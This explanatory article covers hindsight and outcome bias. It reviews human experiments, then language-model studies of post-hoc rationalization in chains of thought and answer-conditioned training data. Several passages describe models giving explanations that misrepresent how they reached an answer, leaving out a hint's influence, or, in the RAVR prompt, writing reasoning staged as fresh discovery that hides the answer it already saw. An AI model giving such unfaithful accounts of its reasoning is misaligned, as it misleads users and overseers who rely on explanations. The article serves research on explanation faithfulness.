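# How knowing the answer distorts the explanations that language models give

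## What outcome knowledge is and how it can affect an explanation

Outcome knowledge is access to the correct, reported or suggested answer to a question before or while one judges or explains it. The term comes from psychology. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the reprint of a 1975 paper, used it for the knowledge of how an event turned out, which people have when they judge the event afterward but not when they judge it in advance. Fischhoff found that people who had read an outcome rated it as more likely than people who had not, and were largely unaware of its influence on them.

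Psychologists distinguish two errors that can follow. Hindsight bias is overestimating how predictable an outcome was, or how well one would have predicted it, after learning what happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who put Barack Obama's chance of winning the presidency at about 60% in August 2008, but concluded after his victory in November that it had been at least 80%. Outcome bias is judging the quality of a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988) studied it with medical choices and monetary gambles in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. Both errors can occur in the same case. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) gives the example of a patient who dies after a risky operation. Hindsight bias makes the death seem more foreseeable than it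 was, and outcome bias lowers people's opinion of the surgeon or of the decision to operate.

A related problem arises with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies. Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they give a final answer. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this process formally as a model taking a query q and a prompt p and generating steps C = (c₁, c₂, …, c_T), which then yield an answer a.

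In that scheme the answer comes last. But if the answer was in the prompt, the model may have settled on it before writing the chain of thought. The chain may then be a post-hoc rationalization, reasoning text written to justify an already fixed answer. This can also happen when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "pre-committed answer" for any answer that a model has determined before its chain of thought begins, whatever the source.

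### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep the two separate. They gave the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction. They argued that asking people to rate explanations doesn't help to measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a strict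 test will nearly always find a mismatch.

A correct answer is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful. Shen and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. Of 790 correct answers, 185 came with chains that the experts judged unfaithful; of 393 wrong answers, 189 came with chains they judged faithful. The experts inferred these labels from signs in the text, such as skipped steps, because nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, and *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that different proxies give different results on the same data. A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still lists validating faithfulness measures as an open problem.

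### Three routes by which an answer reaches a model

A model can get the answer from its prompt, its training data, or a generator, which is another model (or another copy of the same model) that writes the first model's training examples.

Outcome knowledge is easiest to see when it comes from the prompt. A user states an opinion, a document reports what happened, or an experimenter adds a hint, which is text that suggests or reveals an answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a line that attributes one option of a multiple-choice question to a Stanford professor. The experimenters pick that option at random from those the model did not choose without the hint.

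Training data is harder to inspect. Developers train a model on a very large body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. That text thins out around a date known as the knowledge cutoff, and the weights may hold the outcome of anything that happened earlier. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of how well models forecast events, therefore removes every search record dated after the day on which the model is supposed to be forecasting. It also applies a filter based on each model's knowledge cutoff, because blocking documents doesn't remove an outcome already in the weights.

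The generator route involves fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller, selected set of examples. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. Developers sample chains of thought for a set of problems, keep those that reach the correct final answer, and fine-tune a model on them. When sampling fails on a hard problem, developers often show the generator the correct answer and ask for a chain that reaches it. The student, the model that trains on the result, then learns to imitate text from a generator that saw the answer, although the student's own prompt doesn't include it. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) applies the idea to mathematics by giving the generator a theorem and a finished proof and asking it to write a proof idea that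 could have led to that proof.

### One problem, worked twice

Take an invented problem. An indoor theatre has 200 seats and, a week before opening night, has sold 140 of them. Its last four productions sold 30, 75, 45 and 70 more tickets in their final week, in that order. The forecast is for heavy rain. Will the night sell out? A model with only this information might write:

> The theatre needs 60 more sales to sell out. Two of the last four productions sold at least that many in their final week. Heavy rain will put off some late buyers, so the chance of a sell-out is about 45%. Answer: no.

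Now suppose the prompt adds that the night did sell out, and asks for reasoning from the earlier information that leads to this answer:

> Early demand was strong, with 140 of 200 seats sold a week ahead. The most recent production sold 70 tickets in its final week, more than the 60 needed here. Rain matters little to an indoor theatre. A sell-out was very likely, at about 85%, so the answer is yes.

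This version contradicts none of the facts given, but it leaves out the two weak productions, relies on the latest one, and mentions the rain without treating it as a reason for doubt. A filter that keeps only correct answers would keep this passage and discard the more balanced one. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt of this kind, which states the correct answer and asks for "plausible reasoning for this answer". The researchers used it to deliberately train a model to display post-hoc reasoning.

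Some notation helps here. Let Q be the question, A the answer and R the reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, write P(R|Q) for the distribution of reasoning that a model produces from the question alone, and P(R|Q,A) for the distribution when the answer is visible as well. Reasoning is answer-blind if the model produced it without access to the answer. It is answer-conditioned if the prompt showed the answer and asked the model to reach it. Since a model writes token by token, with R = (r₁, r₂, …, r_T), the probability of a whole passage is a product:

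P(R|Q) = P(r₁|Q) × P(r₂|Q, r₁) × … × P(r_T|Q, r₁, …, r_T₋₁)

In P(R|Q,A), the answer appears in each of these factors, so it can distort the opening sentence as easily as the conclusion. But the same passage can come from either distribution. A model with no access to the outcome might sometimes write the 85% version too, only less often, so a single suspicious passage is weak evidence of where it came from.

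The notation omits the instruction given to the model. Lee and colleagues found that instructing a model to reason toward the answer does more damage in training than the answer's presence alone.

### Four effects that are easy to confuse

The second theatre passage has a different answer from the first, different reasons and more confidence, and it leaves out the influence of the known result. These four effects can occur separately, and measuring one gives little information about the others.

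A changed answer is the simplest effect to count. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* evaluates only questions where the model switches to the hinted option. This is a sensible way to make sure the hint had an effect, but it excludes every case in which the hint changes the model's reasons without changing its answer. If the answer-blind model had put the chance of a sell-out at 55%, both passages would have ended in "yes", and the second could still have been a one-sided selection of the facts.

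Reasons can change in several ways. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* distinguishes confabulation, in which the model states false premises that support the imposed answer, from non-entailment, in which the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow from them. The theatre passage has a different fault, selective explanation, which made up about a fifth of the signs of unfaithfulness that the experts working with Shen and colleagues recorded.

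Confidence here can mean the probability the model states, which rose from 45% to 85%, or how certain the model is of each next token in a passage. Peng and colleagues measure the second. At each token, they compare the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities (its uncertainty about the next token) with and without the answer in view, then average the difference over the passage. If two continuations are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit; if seeing the answer makes one of them 90% likely, the entropy drops to about 0.47 bits. The drop can be large even when the passage contains no words from the answer. The measure does not show whether the model would also state a higher probability if asked.

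An explanation may also fail to acknowledge the outcome knowledge that influenced it. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint can shift the distribution of a model's answers even when the chain of thought never mentions it. Sometimes the omission is deliberate. The prompt in *RAVR* (2025) gives a model the reference answer and asks for a monologue that reads as a "first-encounter, real-time discovery", with no sign that the model has already seen the answer. However, omission alone is weak evidence that the reasons were invented. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without stating the hint. Acknowledging the outcome also doesn't restore omitted facts. The theatre passage would still leave out the two weak productions if it admitted that the night sold out.

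### Legitimate updating and distortion

Changing one's mind after learning an outcome is ordinary learning. A physician who sees a tumour on a new X-ray should use that X-ray to plan treatment. Roese and Vohs call it unreasonable to expect another physician, who had only the earlier X-ray, to have known what the later one revealed. In Fischhoff's example, a judge knows of four near-identical wars between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, two of which the Gurkas won. Learning that the Gurkas won a fifth should raise the judge's estimate of their chance of winning such a war above 50%; a simple count would put it at three in five.

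An outcome can be evidence about the past. Baron and Hershey point out that someone judging a decision without knowing what information the decision-maker had may reasonably suspect, after a disaster, that there were warning signs. They gave their participants all the relevant probabilities so that the outcome could add no information.

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, a 2019 philosophy paper, Hedden argues that even someone who holds all the earlier evidence may be unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines a person analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember which of two formulas is right. One gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, the other gives 0.001, and the analyst considers them equally likely to be right. The analyst then learns that the exposed person did get cancer. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the two formulas go from even to 999 to 1 in favour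 of the first, so the analyst can rationally raise their estimate of how strongly the old data pointed to cancer from 0.5 to about 0.998.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *only fools avoid hindsight bias*, extends the argument to one's own past opinions. According to the post, people who trust their own judgement but are unsure how confident they were that an event would happen should raise their estimate of that confidence when it does. Commenters objected that a forecaster who gave a number can simply report it, and that mixing in later information makes the forecaster look better. The objection seems right wherever a record exists, and the post grants that its argument doesn't apply to people who are certain what their earlier judgement was. Without a record, the outcome is reasonable evidence of earlier confidence, though Hedden allows that people may still give it too much weight.

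So the error lies in misstating what one would have concluded without the outcome, not in using the outcome. The theatre's manager should take the sell-out into account when planning the next production, but would be wrong to report that the figures had led to an estimate of 85% a week beforehand. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias in news writing, makes a similar distinction. It counts a text as showing hindsight bias if it calls a policy's failure obvious from the beginning, but not if it describes analysts as divided at the time and then adds that the critics proved right.

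Some developers write this standard into the prompts for their generators, though the output may not meet it. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), the prompt for correcting a student's faulty reasoning describes the supplied answer as "a checking hint, not evidence" and forbids inventing facts to justify it. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* explicitly tells its generator to avoid hindsight bias.

### Rerunning a model without the answer

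Once a person knows an outcome, nobody can observe what they would have thought without it, so psychologists compare groups or collect a judgement beforehand. With a model, an experimenter can delete the answer from the prompt and run the same weights again in a new session that contains nothing from the old one. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) did this with two older models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. They ran decisions such as loans and promotions with and without the applicant's race and gender, which let them measure bias in a single decision. This is impossible with people. Telling the models to answer as if they did not know the applicant's race and gender moved their responses, on average, further from those they gave when that information was removed.

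Each rerun is one draw from P(R|Q). An experimenter could take a few hundred such draws for the theatre problem, and as many from P(R|Q,A), then compare the share of "yes" answers, how often the weak productions are mentioned, and the average stated probability. The experimenter would need to count mentions of the known result only in the draws from P(R|Q,A).

The method depends on removing the information completely. When Christian and Mazor had GPT-4.1 write the redacted prompts for its own copy, with an instruction to ignore race and gender, a third of the prompts still contained gendered pronouns. A fresh context clears only the prompt. If the model learned the answer from its training data, the answer is still in the weights, and the comparison needs a model with an earlier knowledge cutoff or an event too recent for the model to have learned. If the answer was instead given to a generator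 that wrote the student's training data, the experimenter has to run the generator without the answer and train a second student on its output. Lee and colleagues did this with the same generator, problems and correctness filter, and the student trained on reasoning chains written with the answer was less accurate.

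## Experiments on people who learn the outcome

Fischhoff randomly assigned students in Israel to five groups and gave them a 150-word description of an event. One group, called Before, read only the description. The four After groups also read a sentence saying which of four possible outcomes had occurred. Each After group was given a different outcome, so three of them were given a false one. Every group then estimated the probability of all four outcomes in light of the passage and rated how relevant each fact had been to the result.

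The best-known passage describes the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. The Gurkas were few, but they were brave and fought in mountains that suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

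Students who read no outcome gave a British victory, the actual outcome, an average probability of 33.8%. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False reports had a similar effect. The average probability of a Gurka victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who read that the Gurkas had won. For students who read that the conflict had ended in a stalemate, the average probability of that outcome rose from 32.3% to 48.0% without a settlement and from 12.3% to 27.0% with one.

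Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than people who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The report roughly doubled the odds people assigned to an outcome, and it had more effect on outcomes that had seemed unlikely. But only 2.1% of the After students gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%, so most still thought that things could have gone differently.

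### Changes in the reasons

The relevance ratings show how an outcome affects people's reasons. These are some of the averages for the Gurka passage, on a seven-point scale:

| Fact in the passage | No outcome | British victory reported | Gurka victory reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| The enemy was hard to find in the mountains | 4.39 | 5.72 | 3.72 |
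| The Gurkas were brave and on ground that suited them | 5.50 | 4.61 | 4.11 |
| The campaign began in November 1814 and was "not glorious" | 4.50 | 4.61 | 5.89 |

The first row makes sense, since officers learning from their defeats would help explain a British victory. The third is harder to explain. Courage and favourable ground seem obvious reasons for a Gurka victory, yet students who read that the Gurkas won rated them less relevant than students who read no outcome. With about 16 students in each group, some of these differences are probably noise. In all six runs, however, the outcome people had read had a statistically significant effect on which facts they considered relevant. The average relevance of the facts hardly changed, so the outcome shifted weight from some facts to others without making the passage as a whole seem more informative.

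In the two runs where Fischhoff asked about it, students who knew the outcome reported relying less on the passage and more on outside knowledge than students who didn't. In a later experiment, students who knew the outcome also gave more reasons for their judgements, but the content of those reasons was too difficult to analyse, so we don't know how they differed. Fischhoff suggested that knowing what happened makes it easier to know where to look for reasons and which ones to accept. A fuller explanation may therefore reflect knowledge of the outcome rather than better foresight.

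### Misjudging what one would have thought

In the first experiment, Fischhoff did not ask the After students to set the outcome aside, so they may simply have learned something from it. In the second, he gave 80 other students an outcome to read and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points above those of the Before groups on average, which was not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. Either they did not notice the outcome's influence, or they could not undo it.

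The Gurka case was the exception. Students who tried to disregard a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, close to the 29.4% from a comparable group that had read no outcome. Fischhoff attributed the weak result to sampling error. But students who had read of a British victory still believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution without being told the outcome, while those who had read of a Gurka victory believed they would have seen that it was irrelevant. So a person can give nearly the right probability and still misreport which facts would have led to it.

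In the third experiment, 94 students who knew the outcome guessed how students at other universities, who did not know it, had answered. A comparison group made the same guess without knowing the outcome. Knowing the outcome raised the guesses by 8.7 points on average. For a Gurka victory, the average guess was 24.5% without this knowledge and 42.6% with it. The students who knew the outcome also expected the others to have seen the same facts as relevant, even though they saw those facts as relevant only in hindsight. An investigator who reviews someone else's decision after an accident faces the same difficulty.

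### The hypothetical design and the memory design

Fischhoff's second experiment used what psychologists call a hypothetical design. As Roese and Vohs explain, one group judges without knowing the outcome, and another learns the outcome and then judges as if it did not know it. The difference between the groups' judgments is the hindsight bias. Nobody in the second group ever made a prediction, so faulty memory cannot explain the difference. The experimenter can also invent outcomes, as Fischhoff did. But the design measures only the average bias, so it cannot identify which individuals were biased. In the first experiment, slightly over 70% of the After students gave the reported outcome a higher probability than the Before average. Around half would probably have been above that average even without hindsight bias, so the 70% figure is not the share of students who were biased.

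In a memory design, the same person makes a prediction and later tries to recall it. Fischhoff and Beyth used this design to study predictions about President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Just before the trips, students estimated the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. The estimates they remembered were higher than the originals for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

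This design compares each person's recollection with a record, so it can show that a particular recollection is wrong. But it doesn't separate memory from reconstruction, because people who remember their original number can repeat it and only those who have forgotten it have to reconstruct it. A smaller bias may therefore reflect better memory rather than better reconstruction. Roese and Vohs report that people show less hindsight bias when they processed the original question and answer more thoroughly.

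Roese and Vohs also divide hindsight bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). Researchers can detect it only by comparing the memory with a record of that judgement. Inevitability is the belief that events could not have gone otherwise ("It had to happen"). Foreseeability is the belief that one could personally have predicted them ("I knew it would happen"). Researchers measure the last two with ratings, for example by asking people whether a stock's performance was easy to predict when they bought it.

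These components can move in opposite directions. After a failure at work, a person may find an explanation that makes the failure seem inevitable, but insist that nobody could have foreseen it, because admitting that someone could have would mean accepting blame. Roese and Vohs arrange the components in levels, with foreseeability at the top, where it can influence the two below, though they call the evidence for this structure sparse.

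### The size of the effect and attempts to replicate it

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size, d, of 0.39. d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If judgements follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know an outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't know it, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

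An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, reported a correlation of r = 0.17 and called the effect small. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.34 / 0.985 ≈ 0.35,

so the two results are close despite looking quite different. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities, can produce unusually large effects. The two meta-analyses disagree about expertise. According to Roese and Vohs, the earlier one linked it to less hindsight bias, while the later one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation.

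Direct replications of Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it closely with 890 people and found the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives their average effect as d = 0.60, larger than would be expected from either meta-analysis. Chen and colleagues also replicated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff in which people judged the results of scientific studies. FORRT reports an average effect of d = 0.40 among 608 people in that replication.

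Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same Fischhoff experiment in a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. Pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect in the expected direction, d = 0.12. FORRT lists a second failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but its title and result are so similar that the two may describe the same data.

The Brazilian result, like Fischhoff's own weak result for the Gurka case, is a reason to doubt that these particular stories reliably produce a large effect. Researchers have found hindsight bias with many other materials, so the result casts little doubt on the bias in general.

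### Why it happens

One explanation, which Fischhoff listed as a possibility, is anchoring. A person who knows that the British won may start from 100%, the most obvious number, and then adjust downward for the ways they might have lost. People usually adjust too little, so the estimate stays too high. Anchoring explains the shift in probabilities well, but it explains less well why people who believe different outcomes occurred find different facts important.

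Fischhoff preferred the explanation that people immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know about the event, which changes what the earlier facts mean to them. Because this happens without effort, people may not notice it, which would explain why the students in the second experiment could not undo it. Fischhoff also suggested that people may work backwards from the outcome to its causes, and compared this with solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could get lost.

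Roese and Vohs separate this idea into two processes. The more automatic one is knowledge updating, in which new information activates whatever in memory agrees with it, while information that disagrees stays inactive. In a 1999 study by Carli, people read about a romantic encounter, and some learned that it ended in rape. A week later, those people misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending. This goes beyond reweighing existing facts, because some of what they remembered was false.

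Sense-making is more deliberate and consists of building a causal story. The better the story, the stronger the bias tends to be. A surprising outcome can also strengthen the bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people accept that the future has many causes with many possible effects, but when they look back they start from the one effect that occurred and search for its causes. That leaves out the other results the same causes could have had, and the role of chance.

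Fluency, the ease with which a thought comes to mind, also affects hindsight bias. In several experiments, some people had to give two explanations for an outcome, which is easy, and others had to give ten. Those who gave two showed more hindsight bias. They seem to have mistaken the ease of explaining the outcome for a sign that it had been predictable. The effect disappeared when the experimenters encouraged people to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

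Motives are the least consistent explanation for hindsight bias. People like to see the world as orderly and to feel competent, but the wish to feel competent can either strengthen or weaken the bias. Several studies found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, as if people were avoiding blame. Others found more after bad outcomes. For example, Israelis who had supported Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias after his 1999 election defeat than those who had opposed him. Roese and Vohs suggest that control may account for the difference. People responsible for a failure deny that they could have foreseen it, while bystanders readily claim that they did.

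Motives can't be the whole explanation, because few students in Israel in the 1970s can have cared who won a war in Nepal in 1814. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also concluded that the main cause is probably cognitive, not motivational, based on an asymmetry in the effects they collected. Knowledge updating and sense-making most easily explain the changed relevance ratings, since both directly affect which facts seem important. Anchoring and fluency may add to the effect on probabilities and confidence.

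### Is it a by-product of learning?

If knowledge updating is a main cause of hindsight bias, the bias may be a side effect of useful learning. People who learn a fact improve what they know about the subject and have little reason to preserve their old, worse estimate. When they later need that estimate, they reconstruct it from their improved knowledge, so the reconstruction is closer to the truth than the original was.

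A 2023 experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur supports this view. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, describes how people in that experiment judged a set of objects and then learned the true values of some. They later remembered their judgements as more accurate than they had been, even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind. The bias appeared together with better estimates for new objects, so these people had learned something general that affected both their new estimates and their memories of the old ones.

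This is good evidence about where the bias comes from, but it does not make the recollections accurate. The argument also fits better when people learn the values of several similar objects, which helps them estimate the next one, than when they read a false report about a single war and learn nothing true about it.

Hindsight bias may also make it harder to learn from events. Fischhoff argued that people test their understanding of the world against what happens, and that they have little reason to revise it if the past doesn't surprise them. Roese and Vohs cite studies in which people were more confident in horse-race bets after a procedure that encouraged hindsight bias, and in which investment bankers with more of the bias earned less. The second finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the bias reduced earnings. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, a 2025 retrospective,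 states that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

### Judging a decision by its result

Fischhoff's students misjudged probabilities, but Baron and Hershey wanted to know whether an outcome would change how people judge a decision even when the probabilities were fixed. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

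Twenty undergraduates rated the thinking behind a physician's decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The risk was 8% in both versions, so the difference should not be due to students estimating a higher risk when the patient died. Each student rated both versions, at different points in a list of 15 cases, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

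Baron and Hershey also found that students' ratings of a decision depended on how the rejected option would have turned out. In one case, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated taking the certain money at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when they learned that it would have won.

Baron and Hershey then tested whether knowing the outcome changes how much weight people give to arguments, as it had changed how relevant Fischhoff's students judged facts to be. In a second experiment, 41 people rated the importance of reasons for and against each decision, such as the chance that surgery would kill the patient. When a physician had decided to operate, people gave more weight to the reasons in favour if the operation went well than if it went badly. The outcome did not have this effect when the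 patient had decided, or in cases about medical tests, although it still affected how people rated those decisions. Changes in how people weigh reasons can therefore account for only part of outcome bias, and Baron and Hershey could not explain why these changes appeared in some cases but not others.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. This gap (d = 1.10) was much larger than in the original study.

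But the participants in the two studies had different views about whether outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said outcomes should not count. Most people in the later study thought they should, so their ratings followed their own standard, even if the standard is a poor one. The 44 who thought outcomes should probably or definitely not count are a better test of whether people fail to apply a rule they accept. They also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Neither study had a group that learned no outcome, so neither could show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

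Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent short case descriptions to 191 Dutch physicians, mostly emergency physicians, and randomly varied whether each case ended well, ended badly or had no stated ending. In an abdominal-pain case with reasonable care, 84% of those who learned no outcome considered the care adequate, compared with 88% after a good outcome and 44% after a bad one. In a chest-pain case with poor care, the good outcome had the larger effect. There, 8% considered the care adequate without an outcome, compared with 24% after a good outcome and 5% after a bad one.

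The same physicians also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. For the abdominal pain case, the average estimate was 14.9% among those who read no outcome and 32.4% among those who read a bad one. In a headache case with excellent care, neither the estimates nor the ratings of care differed significantly between the groups. Plaum and colleagues suggest that physicians recognised the bad outcome in this case as unlikely, whatever they had read, because it was so rare. Years of clinical experience made no difference to the ratings.

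Unlike Baron and Hershey, Plaum and colleagues let the physicians judge the risks themselves. Some physicians may have rated the care as inadequate because the bad outcome now seemed more likely, and others because they held the result itself against the doctor. The study shows both biases in the same physicians but does not show how much of the fall from 84% to 44% came from each.

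## Experiments that show a model the outcome before it judges

Researchers can repeat Fischhoff's method with a language model. They keep a scenario fixed, change only whether they show the model an outcome or which outcome they show it, and compare its judgements. The first large studies of this kind appeared in 2023 and 2024. Developers have since replaced the models those studies tested, so the results are not a guide to how current models behave.

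In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a decision task that differed in the part meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o then filled in details from 200 management scenarios, such as a manager at a drug company deciding whether to start a late-stage trial. Five variants of each scenario produced 1,000 pairs per bias. Each model answered the two versions in separate calls, so its first answer could not influence its second.

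Most of the tests use this score:

m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the two versions, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a shift in the expected direction gives a positive score. If a model's estimate rises from 60% to 90%, the score is 30/90, or about 0.33. A rise from 20% to 30% gives the same score, although the estimate moved only 10 points.

Every model scored above zero on hindsight bias, with an average of 0.33, compared with 0.01 for answers chosen at random. Scores ran from 0.12 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same family, scored only 0.17. The low Llama score may not reflect better judgement, since that model failed to choose an option in a third of all its test cases. Malberg and colleagues did not give the tests to people, and their average cannot be compared with the 0.39 that Guilbault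 and colleagues found in human studies, because the two numbers are on different scales.

### Larger effects than in people

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) compared models with people in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*. They ran Kneer and Skoczeń's experiment on legal responsibility 100 times each on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro. They illustrate the problem with two equally drunk drivers, John, who hits a pedestrian, and Paul, who gets home safely. People often judge John more harshly, partly because the accident seems more likely once it has happened.

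In the experiment, the model read a story and estimated how likely a bad outcome was. It then learned either that the story had ended badly or that it had ended without harm, and gave six ratings. Two concerned probability: how likely the bad outcome had been, and how much reason the person in the story had to expect it. The other four concerned recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment. The model's first estimate was still in the prompt, so the model could have given the same estimate again by copying it.

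In Kneer and Skoczeń's study, the outcome significantly affected all of people's ratings except recklessness, with a largest effect of d = 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, it affected all six ratings, with d between 1.43 and 5.97. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.83 means that about 80% of one group is above the other group's average. At 1.43 the share is 92%, and near 6 the two groups barely overlap.

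The data from two of the models were messier. Only 28 of Gemini Pro's 100 runs produced usable answers, and in those the ending affected only the two probability ratings. Llama 2's estimates differed between the groups before it had read any ending (d = 0.60), so the ending may not explain all of its later difference.

The models' values of d are large partly because their ratings varied less than people's, with an average standard deviation of 0.88 against 1.62. If people's ratings had varied as little as the models', the same gap in rating points would have given a human effect of about 1.5 instead of 0.83. Low variation could account for the smallest of the model effects, but not for the largest. The spread also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies, and Almeida and colleagues chose each model's temperature after a few trial runs. A hundred runs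 of one model are also not equivalent to a hundred people with different opinions. The study is therefore good evidence that the endings influenced these models, but weaker evidence of how much more they influenced models than people.

In another version of the experiment, people and models saw both endings. The ending then affected all of people's ratings much less, and its effects were small at most, except on blame and punishment. Seeing both endings also reduced the differences in GPT-4's ratings. Only its ratings of blame and punishment still differed significantly between the endings, and it put the probability of harm at 50% for both in all 99 usable runs.

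By contrast, when Claude 2.1 was shown both outcomes, the effects on its ratings of expectation, recklessness and negligence shrank but remained large, while the effects on its ratings of blame and punishment grew. Llama 2 showed larger effects on five of the six ratings. Showing a model both outcomes therefore does not reliably remove the bias.

The ratings of blame and punishment should be interpreted separately because they can reflect views about justice as well as misjudged probabilities. A person or a model may believe that a driver who injures someone deserves more punishment than one who got lucky, without thinking that the injury was more likely.

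### Prompt wording, familiar tests and real evidence

The wording of the prompt can change the result, and even its direction. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that four configurations of recent models gave slightly lower probabilities when the prompt disclosed an outcome and told them to set it aside. Removing that instruction raised the estimates of one of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, by about 4 percentage points. Models might overcorrect when told to set the outcome aside, but Jhang's results do not identify the cause.

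A model may recognise the test, and this is harder to rule out. Almeida and colleagues used stories from a published study with materials online, and Jhang used items from a public collection. Fischhoff's Gurka passage would carry an even greater risk, because a model may have learned both who won the war and what Fischhoff found. A model that recognises an experiment could make the bias look larger by reproducing the published result, or hide it by giving the answer that a careful reasoner is supposed to give. Malberg and colleagues reduced this problem by generating new scenarios, but their test designs still came from the psychological literature.

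Another difficulty is that an outcome can be real evidence. *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how exposure to future data affects models' judgements about patients. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that models that saw complete clinical timelines showed shifts sensitive to hindsight. Jhang describes the shifts as consistent with hindsight, which is suitably cautious.

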